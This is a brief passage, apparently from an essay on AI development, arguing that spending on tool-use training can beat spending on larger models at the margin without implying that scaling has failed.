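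A developer can also spend less on parameters without believing that scaling has failed. If another billion dollars would improve results more when spent on training the current model to use tools than on building a larger one, tool training is the better choice, even though both would help. That could change once the model uses its tools well, because its remaining mistakes may then come from reasoning that only better training can improve.
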